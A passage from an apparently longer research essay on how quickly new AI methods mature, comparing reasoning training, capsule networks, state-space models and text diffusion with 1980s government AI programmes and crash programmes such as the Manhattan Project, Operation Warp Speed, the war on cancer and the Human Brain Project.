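But the four months cover only catching up with a method that another company had shown to work. The other cases are timed from when somebody first stated the idea. In March 2022, researchers published STaR, a method that trains a language model on those of its own chains of reasoning that end in correct answers. By that count, it took two and a half years to show that the idea worked, with large models and computers available throughout. OpenAI's announcement probably saved its rivals a lot of time by showing them which of many ideas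 was worth pursuing.

Adding reasoning had a large effect on performance for such a modest change. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each predicted later results. For three of the measures, the best fit was two separate lines, one for models with reasoning and one for models without. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks with only five attempts allowed, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI cautions that the gains may be limited to areas like mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that several other changes happened in the same months.

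### Methods that haven't taken over

Capsule networks are a useful comparison with the transformer because Google researchers published the main papers on both in 2017. Hinton had proposed the idea of capsules in 2011 to fix a weakness of convolutional networks, which can detect two eyes, a nose and a mouth without testing whether they are arranged as a face. In a capsule network, each small group of units represents a part of an object and its position and angle, and the network combines parts that fit together. The 2017 version did about as well as the best networks on handwritten digits but much worse on small colour photographs. It was also slow because it needed several rounds of calculation to match parts to objects.

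Hinton, who worked on capsules, was one of the most famous people in the field, and his employer had enormous computing resources. The capsule and transformer teams had similar support and needed only small experiments, so money can't explain why transformers took over and capsules didn't.

State-space models have had partial success. In 2021, Stanford researchers published an influential version called S4, which did far better than transformers on artificial tests with very long inputs. Two researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Princeton introduced Mamba in December 2023, and it matched transformers on ordinary text at sizes up to about three billion parameters. But Mamba compresses earlier text into a fixed-size summary, so it can lose an exact name or number that attention could look up.

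Developers have combined state-space layers with attention, as NVIDIA did in Nemotron 3 Ultra. Five years after S4, state-space layers are part of some large models but haven't replaced attention. If a rival method has one clear strength, developers can often add that strength to the existing method, which gives them less reason to switch.

Text diffusion also dates from 2021, and as of late 2026 it is faster to run than an ordinary LLM but still more expensive to train. Image diffusion was about the same age when it suddenly overtook GANs, so five years without overtaking LLMs doesn't prove that text diffusion will fail. However, image diffusion beat GANs with a similar training budget, and text diffusion has not yet beaten ordinary LLMs on those terms.

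### A catalogue of smaller inventions

The successful methods in the table all started cheaply, at least where the costs are public, but four famous cases may not be representative. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied a larger group of 36 inventions used in pretraining two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each invention, he added up the compute used to train all the models reported in the original paper and noted the speed of the hardware.

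Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no training compute. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so a few test steps are enough to show they work, although some of those tests need thousands of chips. The other 27 needed between 2 × 10^18 FLOP, for a memory-saving form of attention, and 4 × 10^23 FLOP, for a way of training models to predict several tokens at once. The transformer, the most important method on the list, needed less compute than all but three of the 27.

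Barnett then asked how many of these inventions would have been possible if governments had limited the compute available to researchers. About half used no more compute than it took to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half were possible with the computing speed of eight H100 chips. The effect of such a cap would probably be smaller than these figures suggest, because researchers with less compute would design experiments that need less of it.

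However, among inventions that needed substantial compute, the total compute used grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continues, the median in 2028 will be 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $2.5 million at Magic's price. A startup could afford that, but few university groups could. But the compute used in notable training runs has grown faster, about fourfold a year, so the experiments behind these inventions are getting smaller relative to the models they improve.

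It isn't clear that new inventions need this much computing power. Researchers at companies with large computers may use them simply because they can, and companies produced 29 of the 36 inventions. The catalogue also leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and the private methods of labs like OpenAI and Anthropic. Because it only covers inventions that ended up in transformers, it contains just one example of a new paradigm. It is good evidence that researchers can improve the current method with little computing power, but weak evidence about how much they would need to find a replacement.

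### Are the waits getting shorter?

Convolutional networks took about 25 years to go from discovery to maturity, image diffusion seven, the transformer three to five, and reasoning training about three. These times have generally shortened, but that doesn't necessarily mean the next method will take only a year or two.

Part of this trend would appear even if methods were not maturing any faster. Suppose methods have always taken between 1 and 25 years to mature, with every length equally likely. All the methods discovered in 2000 would have matured by now, after an average of 13 years. Of those discovered in 2020, only the ones that took six years or less would have matured, after an average of 3.5 years. The slow methods of the 2020s would not have matured yet, and state-space models and text diffusion could turn out to be among them.

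Reasoning training was the fastest of these changes, but it was too small to count as a new paradigm. Without it, the apparent trend rests on three cases, two of which involve images. Counting failures would weaken the evidence further, but researchers rarely publish a paper to say that they have given up on an idea, so nobody knows how many methods looked as promising as diffusion did in 2015 and then failed.

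The time from demonstration to maturity is more consistent. It was about two years or less in every successful case except the transformer, which needed far more compute than anyone had previously used for a language model. If someone clearly demonstrated a successor to the LLM today, a reasonable guess is that it would mature in two or three years, provided it could use existing chips and much of the existing software.

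The time between proposing a method and demonstrating that it works has varied from zero to 23 years. In the cases we can check, the cost of a decisive experiment doesn't seem to have determined how long this took. Missing data, missing techniques and a lack of interest mattered more. The money in AI can help with all three, but only if some of it goes to people working on methods that don't yet look competitive. Those methods now face a harder test than the transformer did in 2017, when the strongest translation systems had used about 10^21 FLOP and a transformer trained on one machine in less than a week beat them.

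## Government AI programmes of the 1980s

In the early 1980s, governments began funding large programmes to build intelligent machines. They chose a method first and then paid for everything it seemed to need, from chips to software. Japan and the United States spent about $1.4 billion on the two best-known programmes. Both relied heavily on programs that reason with explicit facts and rules, an approach the field later dropped in favour of neural networks. The programmes were much more expensive than AlexNet, a neural network that ran on two gaming graphics cards thirty years later.

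### Japan's bet on logic

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. Earlier generations of computers had used vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and the fifth was supposed to process "knowledge" instead of data. John McCarthy (1983), one of the founders of AI, complained in a review that this vague term suggested important advances without committing anyone to a particular level of performance.

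The ministry set up an institute called ICOT to run the project. According to ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, the project started from the idea that logical inference would be the core of future computing, so ICOT built everything around logic programming. In logic programming, people write down facts and rules, and the computer looks for a proof. Suppose Ann is Bob's parent, Bob is Carol's parent, and the rule is that a parent's parent is a grandparent. If a user asks for Carol's grandparent, the computer splits the question into two smaller ones, finding Carol's parent, Bob, and then Bob's parent, Ann. A hard problem branches into thousands of such questions, and many processors can work on them at once, so ICOT wanted parallel computers designed for inference.

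By 1992 ICOT had a family of machines with about 1,000 processors in total, plus an operating system and a parallel logic language. It called this the most powerful system in the world for processing symbols. Researchers used the machines for legal reasoning and for analysing genetic data, among other things. ICOT reported that programs ran dozens to hundreds of times faster than on a single processor, but a customer would have compared the whole machine with whatever else the same money could buy.

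*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. The dollar figure assumes 130 yen to the dollar. At the 1982 rate of about 250 yen, the budget comes to roughly $220 million, so dollar figures for the project can differ by a factor of two because of the exchange rate alone. Reported end dates also vary. *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) gives March 1995, which matches the end of a two-year follow-on that ICOT began in April 1993 to merge its technology into ordinary computers.

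### Why ordinary computers caught up

Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, believed that specialised hardware would run a logic language faster, but admitted that he could only speculate until someone ran the experiments. He thought the difficulty was that general-purpose machines could improve enough during a specialised machine's development to cancel out its advantage.

A little arithmetic shows how hard this race is. If ordinary computers double in speed every d years and a special machine takes T years to build, it must start with an advantage of more than

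2^(T/d)

over the ordinary computers on sale when its designers began. With a doubling time of two years, a five-year project needs a 5.7-fold advantage just to break even on the day it is finished, and a ten-year project needs a 32-fold one. Its designers then have to keep improving it at the same pace, which is difficult to pay for when hardly anyone buys it.

Evan Tick's 1992 *ICOT Evaluation Report* describes a similar criticism, that ICOT naively tried to overtake conventional microprocessors, which were getting faster every year. Tick thought Japanese manufacturers had gained some experience of processor design from the project, but could presumably have gained it more conventionally.

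The project's planning may also have made it harder to change course. *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, another outside assessment, argues that nobody can fix the phases, milestones and hardware for ten years of basic research in advance. ICOT did wait until the end of each stage to plan the next one in detail, so it could adjust how it built a logic machine, but it had much less freedom to drop that goal.

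### Whether the project failed

Later writers have viewed the Fifth Generation project more favourably than its reputation suggests. Nakamura and Shibuya judge it by its effect on research and conclude that it met its main objective. They say that commercial competitiveness was never its goal. Colin Garvey (2019) agrees that there were no plans for commercial products. In Garvey's account, American computer experts presented the project as a threat to US dominance, governments across the developed world believed them and funded their own AI programmes, and people later remembered the project as a failure.

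Odagiri and colleagues are more reserved about the project in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research* (1997). They think its most important benefit was spreading new knowledge among companies, and that bringing company researchers together in a temporary institute worked well in a country where people rarely changed employers. But they doubt that the project is a model for others.

These are good reasons not to call the project a waste of money. But ICOT based it on the prediction that logical inference would become the core of computing, and that didn't happen. The project produced trained people and useful research, but not a new paradigm.

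### America's billion dollars

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research with possible military uses, ran the US programme, called Strategic Computing. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) puts the programme's cost between 1983 and 1993 at $1,000,417,775.68, the sum of two sets of accounts that DARPA released after a freedom of information request. This figure is imprecise because the accounts don't show whether the money was spent or only committed, and because secret funds also moved in and out of the budget. A former official thought these transfers roughly cancelled out.

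Only part of Strategic Computing's billion dollars was for AI, and the rest went on things like chips and parallel computers. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) gives federal spending on AI research with and without the programme, and the difference adds up to $435 million from 1984 to 1988. With the programme included, federal funding for AI rose from $106 million to $274 million a year over that period.

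Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, imagined the programme as a pyramid with machine intelligence at the top. Better chips would allow better computers, which would run better AI software. Kahn wanted to follow whichever research looked promising. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, had to persuade Congress and the armed forces to pay for the programme and wanted to promise them specific products. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Kahn thought research was too uncertain for such promises and that naming products in advance was largely futile.

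Cooper won, and DARPA promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots and the Navy a battle management system. It also set a timetable for the research these systems would need. The idea was that demanding targets would drive progress in the underlying technology.

| Part of the programme | What came of it |
|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Cancelled, but Carnegie Mellon University kept developing its own NavLab vehicles |
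| Pilot's Associate | Cancelled after producing some useful components |
| Battle management | Two expert systems that the Navy used for planning and analysis |
| General-purpose expert-system software | Researchers built parts of it but couldn't combine them |
| Computer vision | No method that could reliably make sense of a scene |
| Speech recognition | By 1989, 94% accuracy on a 1,000-word vocabulary, close to real time |
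| Parallel computers | Record speeds, but very hard to program for most uses |

An expert system is a program that applies if-then rules collected from human specialists. Expert systems and computer vision were the two most promising technologies at the outset, but they became the biggest disappointments. Despite a clear timetable, the Army's vehicle couldn't do what DARPA had promised without good vision.

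The targets did help when the technology was nearly ready. Planning military transport, for example, suited expert systems because it involves many well-understood rules. A program called DART cut the job from days or weeks to hours, and the US military used it in 1990 to move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART's contribution to the Gulf War was worth all the programme's spending on AI. DARPA added DART late in the programme, though, when people knew much better what expert systems could do.

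Roland and Shiman conclude that managers can coordinate components that exist or nearly exist, but can't schedule the invention of new ones. This seems right, although Strategic Computing wasn't a clean test of it. The programme made at least eight attempts at a management scheme in ten years, and Congress's budget cuts disrupted it in 1986 and 1987. With steadier management, it might have got more from the same ideas, but it is hard to believe that it would have solved computer vision.

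As parallel computers advanced faster than AI, DARPA eventually shifted its focus to high-performance computing for scientific problems such as weather prediction. That was probably a good use of the money, but it meant giving up on machine intelligence, and Congress never asked what had happened to the original goal.

### The exception of speech recognition

Speech recognition met or exceeded the ambitious goals of 1983, and the method that succeeded came largely from outside mainstream AI. DARPA had first funded the subject on a large scale in 1971, at $3 million a year for five years. Most groups tried to program in rules of English and information about the speaker and what they might want to say. James and Janet Baker, two graduate students who had moved to Carnegie Mellon, instead used statistics about which sounds and words tend to follow one another. Their system soon began to outperform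 the others.

DARPA ended that first programme after a dispute over how to test the results, but IBM and others continued their work. When the agency returned to speech research in 1984, it agreed on tests with the researchers beforehand and held regular evaluations. Everyone could see what worked, so the best techniques spread quickly. The Bakers' company, Dragon Systems, released a dictation program for continuous speech in 1997, 22 years after they finished their doctorates.

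The National Research Council concludes that funders should support competing approaches, including unfashionable ones, because nobody could have predicted which would succeed. It also reports that the evaluations may have narrowed the range of methods researchers tried. A shared test makes it much easier to show that a new paradigm is better, but one that scores badly at first may lose its funding before it has a chance to improve.

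### Alvey and the Lisp machines

Government delegations to the Fifth Generation project's conference concluded that Japan might come to lead the world in computer products, according to Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*. Britain responded with the Alvey programme and the European Commission with a larger one called ESPRIT. Alvey ran for about five years from 1983 and cost roughly £350 million, of which industry paid about £150 million. It covered chips, software engineering and "intelligent knowledge-based systems", which were largely expert systems. Treleaven credits the European programmes with getting companies and universities to work together, though the research became steadily more applied.

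The governments that backed knowledge-based systems in the 1980s were watching one another, so their agreement was weak evidence that the method was right, even if they might have seemed from the outside to have reached it independently. Their agreement also left fewer large funders backing anything else.

Private investors also funded AI. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, cites estimates that around $1 billion was invested in expert systems in 1985 alone, about as much as Strategic Computing spent in a decade. Some of it went to companies such as Symbolics, which sold expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, then the main language of AI research. General-purpose workstations from Sun and others had far more customers, so they improved faster and cost much less. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in the late 1980s, for the same reason that ICOT's hardware lost its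 advantage.

Companies could soon run expert systems on ordinary workstations and personal computers, but cheaper hardware didn't fix the programs' weaknesses. They were still unreliable outside the narrow area their rules covered, they couldn't learn, and collecting and updating the rules was expensive. Expert systems became useful tools, but people no longer saw them as a way to build a mind. By the National Research Council's account, more than 12,000 were in use in the late 1990s, and software companies had absorbed many of the techniques into other products.

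### Who paid for neural networks

Meanwhile, a much smaller group of people was working on neural networks, with money from various sources. The US Office of Naval Research and the System Development Foundation, a private charity, helped fund the work behind the 1986 paper that made backpropagation famous. AT&T paid for Yann LeCun's work on handwriting recognition. German public funds supported the research that produced the LSTM.

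DARPA also commissioned a large study of neural networks in 1987, which compared the networks that computers could simulate with the nervous systems of worms, flies and bees. The agency then started a research programme worth tens of millions of dollars. Roland and Shiman write that this "new connectionism" influenced Strategic Computing but had faded before that programme ended.

A neural network drove one of Strategic Computing's vehicles. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon trained a network called ALVINN on simulated pictures of roads. It took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and readings from a laser range finder, passed them through 29 hidden units and chose a steering direction. It had about 37,000 connections, and AlexNet had roughly 1,600 times as many. On a NavLab van, it followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Later versions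 learned from a few minutes of human driving and could steer at motorway speeds. Strategic Computing's road-following contract helped to pay for the work, so DARPA did help to fund the method that eventually won, although the programme depended on other methods.

Interest in neural networks fell during the 1990s as other kinds of machine learning gave better results. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which had helped bring Geoffrey Hinton to Toronto in 1987, started a programme on neural computation led by Hinton. The programme provided several hundred thousand dollars a year and connected researchers in different cities, including LeCun in New York and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. At about the same time, DARPA resumed funding neural network research, paying LeCun and others to build robots that learned to cross rough ground. A few years later it opened a programme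 on deep learning.

| Programme | Years | Money, not adjusted for inflation | Main AI method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | 1982 to early 1990s | ¥54 billion ($417 million at 130 yen) | Logic programming |
| Strategic Computing | 1983–1993 | $1 billion, partly for AI | Expert systems, with work on vision and speech |
| Alvey | 1983 to late 1980s | About £350 million, partly for AI | Expert systems |
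| DARPA's neural network programme | From the late 1980s | Tens of millions of dollars | Neural networks |
| CIFAR's neural computation programme | 2004 to 2012, when AlexNet appeared | A few million dollars | Neural networks |

CIFAR spent less than a hundredth of what DARPA did, but the comparison isn't fair because CIFAR's grant didn't cover most of the researchers' salaries, laboratories or computers. Universities and other funders paid for those, and there is no good estimate of what the world spent on neural networks in total. CIFAR also looks wise partly because its method won. Many other small programmes backed ideas that failed, and tables like this one leave them out.

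The big programmes also produced resources that neural network researchers later used. In the 1980s DARPA paid for TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech, mainly to help people develop and compare statistical systems. In 2009 Hinton's students used it for one of the first convincing demonstrations of deep networks in speech recognition.

CIFAR's programme shows that a small, long-term grant can keep a few people working on an idea through the years when it looks uncompetitive. At that stage, steady funding may matter more than a large amount. If CIFAR had given Hinton a hundred times as much in 2004, he might not have been able to spend it well, because he would still have lacked a large set of labelled images.

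### Whether the right bet would have paid off in 1990

If DARPA had put the whole billion dollars into neural networks, it would not have produced language models, because the computers were far too slow. The money might have helped with vision, though the usual view is that computers were too slow for that too.

In May 1991 a parallel computer that Intel developed with Strategic Computing money set a speed record of 8.6 billion FLOP per second. The table shows how long some later training runs would have taken on this computer at that speed, which it would not have sustained throughout.

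| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Time on Intel's 1991 machine |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | About 5 × 10^17 | Nearly 2 years |
| The original transformer (2017) | 2.3 × 10^19 | About 85 years |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | More than a million years |

The conventional answer is clearly correct for GPT-3. Training it on a thousand of these machines would still have taken more than a thousand years, so nobody could have built a modern LLM in the early 1990s on any budget, even with full instructions.

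Training AlexNet would have taken two years on the world's fastest computer at the time, but later techniques that cut the computation needed to match it by a factor of 44 would have reduced this to about two weeks. A well-funded agency with perfect hindsight could therefore have demonstrated deep learning on images two decades early. A real agency would have lacked the training know-how and the labelled photographs, which were very hard to collect before the web, but money could have bought some of both. A billion dollars spent on neural networks might have brought the 2012 breakthrough forward by several years, though probably not to 1991, and LLMs would still have had to wait for faster chips.

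The funders chose the wrong method, but that choice mattered less than it first seems. Even if they had correctly picked neural networks in 1983, they could still have had little to show Congress by 1993.

### What is different now

The shortages of compute and data that held back neural networks in the 1980s have mostly ended. Frontier labs already have the compute, and text, images and video are available in enormous quantities. If somebody found a better way to train a neural network, a lab could test it at large scale within months. A method that learns by acting in the world might still have to wait for data, as convolutional networks did.

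Funding is also much larger now. Senator puts corporate investment in AI in 2024 at more than $252 billion, around 250 times what Strategic Computing spent in total. Most of today's money funds a method that already works, while DARPA and ICOT were paying for one that they hoped would work. LLMs have already done far more than expert systems ever did, so the failures of the 1980s give little reason to expect LLMs to fail. The alternative labs are closer modern equivalents of ICOT, because their investors have picked a method before anyone has shown that it can succeed.

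The old problem could return if a new method needed its own hardware, as some of the proposals for brain-like computing do. Senator points out that companies made Lisp machines in small numbers, mainly for research laboratories, whereas some of the richest companies in the world now make AI chips. Those chips are specialised too, but they can run almost any kind of neural network, so text diffusion and world models don't need new ones. Anyone designing new hardware for a method would be in ICOT's position. While they were building their first machine, NVIDIA and its customers would be spending far more on improving the chips it had to beat.

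## Crash programmes in other sciences

The AI programmes of the 1980s, including Japan's Fifth Generation project, spent heavily and missed their main goals. But the United States built an atomic bomb less than seven years after the discovery of fission, and in 2020 drug companies developed Covid-19 vaccines within a year. The usual explanation is that money speeds up research when scientists already know the principle, can test results quickly and are funded to try several rival approaches at once. We can roughly check this against four famous programmes.

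| Programme | What scientists knew at the start | Money | Time | Rival routes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Uranium atoms split and release energy | $2.2 billion ($22 billion in 2008 dollars) | 1942–1946 | Four ways to make bomb material | Two kinds of bomb in 1945 |
| War on cancer | Drugs cured a few cancers, but the causes of most were unclear | $1.6 billion authorised for the first three years | From 1971 | Many | Death rates rose until 1991, then fell by a third |
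| Human Brain Project | Many facts about neurons, but no accepted theory of the brain | €607 million | 2013–2023 | One central plan at first | No simulated brain, but useful maps and tools |
| Operation Warp Speed | How to design several types of vaccine | About $18 billion | From May 2020 | Six vaccines of three types | First US authorisation after seven months |

### The Manhattan Project

Physicists could have discovered fission four years earlier than they did. Enrico Fermi split uranium atoms in 1934 by firing neutrons at them, but didn't realise it. Scientists spent years trying to identify the products, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official US history (Gosling, 2010). Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann finally did so in Berlin in December 1938. A bigger budget might not have helped Fermi, because he had already done the right experiment but misread the result.

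The US government first funded research on a chain reaction in February 1940, with $6,000. In May 1941, an American committee thought a bomb was impossible before 1945. Two months later, a British report estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would be enough for a bomb, and that one could be ready in about two years. Large-scale spending began only after this report.

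The hard part of building an atomic bomb was getting the fissile material. Uranium-235 makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. By May 1942 scientists were considering three ways to separate it: spinning uranium gas in a centrifuge, pushing the gas through a porous barrier, and bending a beam of charged atoms with magnets. A fourth option was to make plutonium from ordinary uranium in a reactor. The scientists couldn't tell which would work best, so they recommended pursuing all four.

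General Leslie Groves, who took over that September, told the reactor scientists that wrong decisions were better than none and that time was worth more than money. The project dropped the centrifuge in November because its parts kept failing, and took the other methods to full-scale production with almost no pilot plants. This caused a lot of trouble. Rust and dirt in the cooling oil shorted out the first magnets, and in spring 1944 the huge gas plant still had no working barrier.

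Groves then added a fifth method, thermal diffusion. Government advisers had dismissed it in 1940, but the Navy had kept funding it separately. The project eventually used its separation methods in sequence, with each plant passing slightly enriched uranium to the next. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium. If Groves had backed only the gas barrier, the favourite in late 1942, he might have had no bomb in 1945. The centrifuge, which he abandoned, later became the standard way to enrich uranium.

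Money mattered once the principle was known. Germany had the same discovery and good physicists, but its government never formed a coherent plan, and Gosling writes that the country was little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. The American effort also cost far more than expected. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives an original estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944, about a fifteenth of the final cost to 1946.

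### Operation Warp Speed

Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health designed a vaccine within days, and the first volunteer received it on 16 March. The US government didn't announce Operation Warp Speed until 15 May, so the programme wasn't responsible for the design. It paid for large trials and for factories to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

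Moderna designed its vaccine quickly because the method had been in development for decades. The vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Cells use it to make a piece of the virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. Researchers showed in 1990 that mRNA injected into mice could make them produce a chosen protein, but the mRNA broke down quickly and caused inflammation. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported that changing one of its building blocks largely prevented the inflammation. Other groups developed fatty particles to carry mRNA into cells, and researchers studying related coronaviruses found which form of the viral protein to use.

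For much of this time, few funders were interested. Karikó struggled to win grants, and the University of Pennsylvania demoted her in 1995. Getting from the mouse experiment to a successful vaccine took thirty years, and Warp Speed sped up only the last few months.

Warp Speed backed six vaccines, two based on mRNA, two on a harmless carrier virus and two on purified protein. Pfizer and BioNTech, which made one of the mRNA vaccines, took no development money from the programme but had an advance order worth nearly $2 billion. US regulators authorised their vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. Two of the other four never got US authorisation.

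Testing was fast because the virus was spreading fast. In Pfizer's trial of about 44,000 people, half of whom got a placebo, 170 participants caught Covid-19 during the period used to measure efficacy. Of these, 162 had received the placebo and eight the vaccine, so the vaccine prevented about 1 − 8/162, or 95%, of cases. The trial took less than four months to get this result.

In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Forty years and billions of dollars later, there was still no licensed vaccine. Almost nobody clears HIV naturally, so vaccine designers first have to find an immune response that would work. Designers of Covid-19 vaccines could try to copy the natural response, since most people recover from the disease.

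### The war on cancer

In January 1971 President Nixon called for the same kind of effort against cancer that "split the atom and took man to the moon". Campaigners had already taken out newspaper advertisements suggesting a cure by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. The National Cancer Act, which Nixon signed that December, authorised about $1.6 billion over three years. The National Cancer Institute's annual budget grew from around $230 million in 1971 to $1 billion in 1980, although inflation accounted for about half of that increase. By 2009 the institute had spent more than $100 billion.

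Some scientists objected at the time. Sol Spiegelman, who studied cancer at Columbia University, compared an all-out effort to trying to reach the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. He had a point. One of the institute's biggest projects was a search for viruses that cause human cancers, and it found none that explained the common ones. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues showed that a cancer gene in a chicken virus had come from a normal chicken gene. This pointed to damaged genes as the cause of cancer, but the first drugs aimed at the proteins such genes make didn't reach patients until around 2000.

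The US death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, rose from about 199 per 100,000 people in the mid-1970s to 215 in 1991, and fell by about a third, to 142, by 2022. This big improvement came decades after the promised cure, and much of it is due to people giving up smoking. The share of patients who live at least five years after diagnosis rose from about half to about 70%, but this partly reflects earlier diagnosis, which lengthens measured survival even if the patient dies on the same date.

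Progress was much faster where doctors already had drugs that worked. They were curing some children with acute leukaemia by 1971, and they eventually raised long-term survival to about 90% by combining and adjusting the same kinds of drugs. Within a few years, the drug cisplatin made most advanced testicular cancers curable. These successes fit the usual explanation better than the programme as a whole does.

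### The Human Brain Project

The European Union's Human Brain Project is the closest of the four to a search for a new AI paradigm. Its original proposal aimed "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". Henry Markram, its founder, said it could simulate a human brain at the level of individual cells within ten years. Many neuroscientists thought this was absurd, since nobody knew which details of the brain a simulation needed or how to tell whether it was right.

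The project was in trouble within a year. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, Markram and the other two members of the executive committee cut much of the research on cognition in 2014, which led 18 laboratories to leave. Several hundred scientists signed a letter asking the European Commission to review the project's science and management. A mediation committee recommended setting fewer, more achievable goals and bringing back cognitive research. In February 2015 the board replaced the executive committee with a larger group.

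The project then put more of its effort into maps, software and shared computing. It produced a detailed atlas of about 200 brain regions and a research platform called EBRAINS. It also developed personalised models to help surgeons find the source of epileptic seizures, and doctors began testing these models in a trial with 356 patients. It never simulated a whole human brain at the level Markram had promised.

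Opinions of the Human Brain Project differ widely. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone et al., 2024) credits it with a "transformative impact" on several fields. Independent experts wrote the assessment, but they did so for the European Commission, which had funded the project. Fred Wolf, a neurophysicist who left after signing the protest letter, told *Scientific American* that he would expect a ten-year project to produce a conceptual breakthrough, and this one hadn't. Both views are reasonable, because the project built good tools without reaching its original goal. Even the assessment says the brain is still not fully understood.

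Pipa and colleagues were especially critical of the Human Brain Project's work on brain-inspired AI, which the original proposal didn't mention. They found it "quite fragmented", with little direct effect on the project's planned applications. The project ran from 2013, the year after AlexNet, to 2023, the year after ChatGPT. Deep learning made enormous progress over that decade without needing a model of the brain.

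But one smaller task went well. Several groups tried to run a standard model of a small piece of cortex as fast as the real tissue works, using supercomputers, graphics chips or neuromorphic hardware, which imitates networks of neurons. The first important results came from a neuromorphic machine called SpiNNaker, and the other groups later got similar ones with newer technology. The task had competing teams, and it also had a known model and a simple test, which the project as a whole lacked.

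### How well the explanation holds up

The explanation fits the broad pattern, but four cases can't show which condition matters most. The two fast programmes had a known principle and fairly quick tests, while the two slower ones mostly lacked both. Pursuing rival routes isn't enough by itself, because cancer researchers tried hundreds and progress was still slow.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a funder backs n independent routes, each with a chance p of working if the underlying principle is sound, and the chance that it is sound is q. The chance that at least one route works is

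q × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

Suppose several routes rely on the same principle, and each has an independent 30% chance of working if that principle is sound. If the principle is certain to be sound, four routes give a 76% chance that at least one works. If the principle has only a 10% chance of being sound, four routes give a 7.6% chance, and adding more can't raise it above 10%. The Manhattan Project was in the first situation by 1942. A funder who doesn't know the right principle has to back routes based on different principles, and may not know of any good ones.

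The condition about testing fits the Manhattan Project less well. Scientists could quickly measure how well each plant enriched uranium, but they tested a complete bomb only once before Hiroshima. That test used the plutonium design, so the uranium bomb was first detonated over Hiroshima.

The blog post *three rules for technological fixes* summarises a slightly different set of conditions, proposed by the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson. The technology must largely embody the cause and effect that solves the problem, people must be able to judge the results by clear criteria, and research should improve a standardised technical core that already exists. Vaccines are their best example. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* reports that they think the first vaccine came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom rather than from basic research.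 People can therefore sometimes find a technical core without understanding why it works, as has often happened in deep learning.

Governments tend to spend heavily when success already looks close, as Roosevelt did after the British report. Fast results after a large investment may therefore be due partly to good timing and partly to the money.

### Whether AI meets the conditions

AI meets most of the conditions when a method is already known but not fully developed, as with text diffusion. Researchers know how to build the models and can test them on a computer in days or weeks, much faster than doctors can test a cancer drug. Small tests can mislead, but larger ones are affordable. At Magic's price, a funder could give each of ten alternatives a hundred runs of 10^24 FLOP for $2.5 billion in total, about a ninth of the Manhattan Project's cost in 2008 dollars. Staff would cost extra,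 and less polished software would waste some of the compute, but several companies could easily pay for such a programme.

So far, no AI company has publicly funded several different approaches at once on a comparable scale. Most rivals in the field are competing to build better LLMs, like several firms all improving the centrifuge, whereas Groves paid for centrifuges, barriers and magnets.

The comparison with uranium is also limited because Groves needed a fixed amount of material, which the government would take at almost any price, while a new AI method has to beat LLMs that keep getting better and cheaper. The Congressional Research Service describes a similar problem in energy research. In the late 1970s the US government began funding large energy projects in response to high oil prices. One programme, for synthetic fuels, ended in 1986, partly because energy prices had fallen. Text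 diffusion could similarly fail to compete with LLMs even if a crash programme improved it a lot.

For a method that nobody has found yet, such as the brain-like algorithm Steven Byrnes expects, AI clearly fails the first condition. Quick tests still help researchers discard bad ideas, but they first need an idea to test. Funding rival routes helps only if at least one of them starts from the right principle. The search for such an algorithm is therefore closer to cancer research in 1971 or the Human Brain Project in 2013, although AI researchers can run far more experiments in a year than either programme could.

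The record therefore supports expecting quick results only after the key discovery has been made. Groves's project took about two and a half years from Roosevelt's final approval to a working bomb, and Warp Speed took seven months. An AI lab that had a method with a clear advantage might move just as fast, but neither programme shows how long it would take to find such a method.

### Sudden jumps in a wider sample

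Four famous cases are a weak basis for a general rule, especially when people chose them because they knew the outcomes. Gross and Sampat (2022) point out that people often invoke the Manhattan Project as a model when they could look at the US Office of Scientific Research and Development. That office started the atomic work and ran dozens of other wartime programmes, most far less famous.

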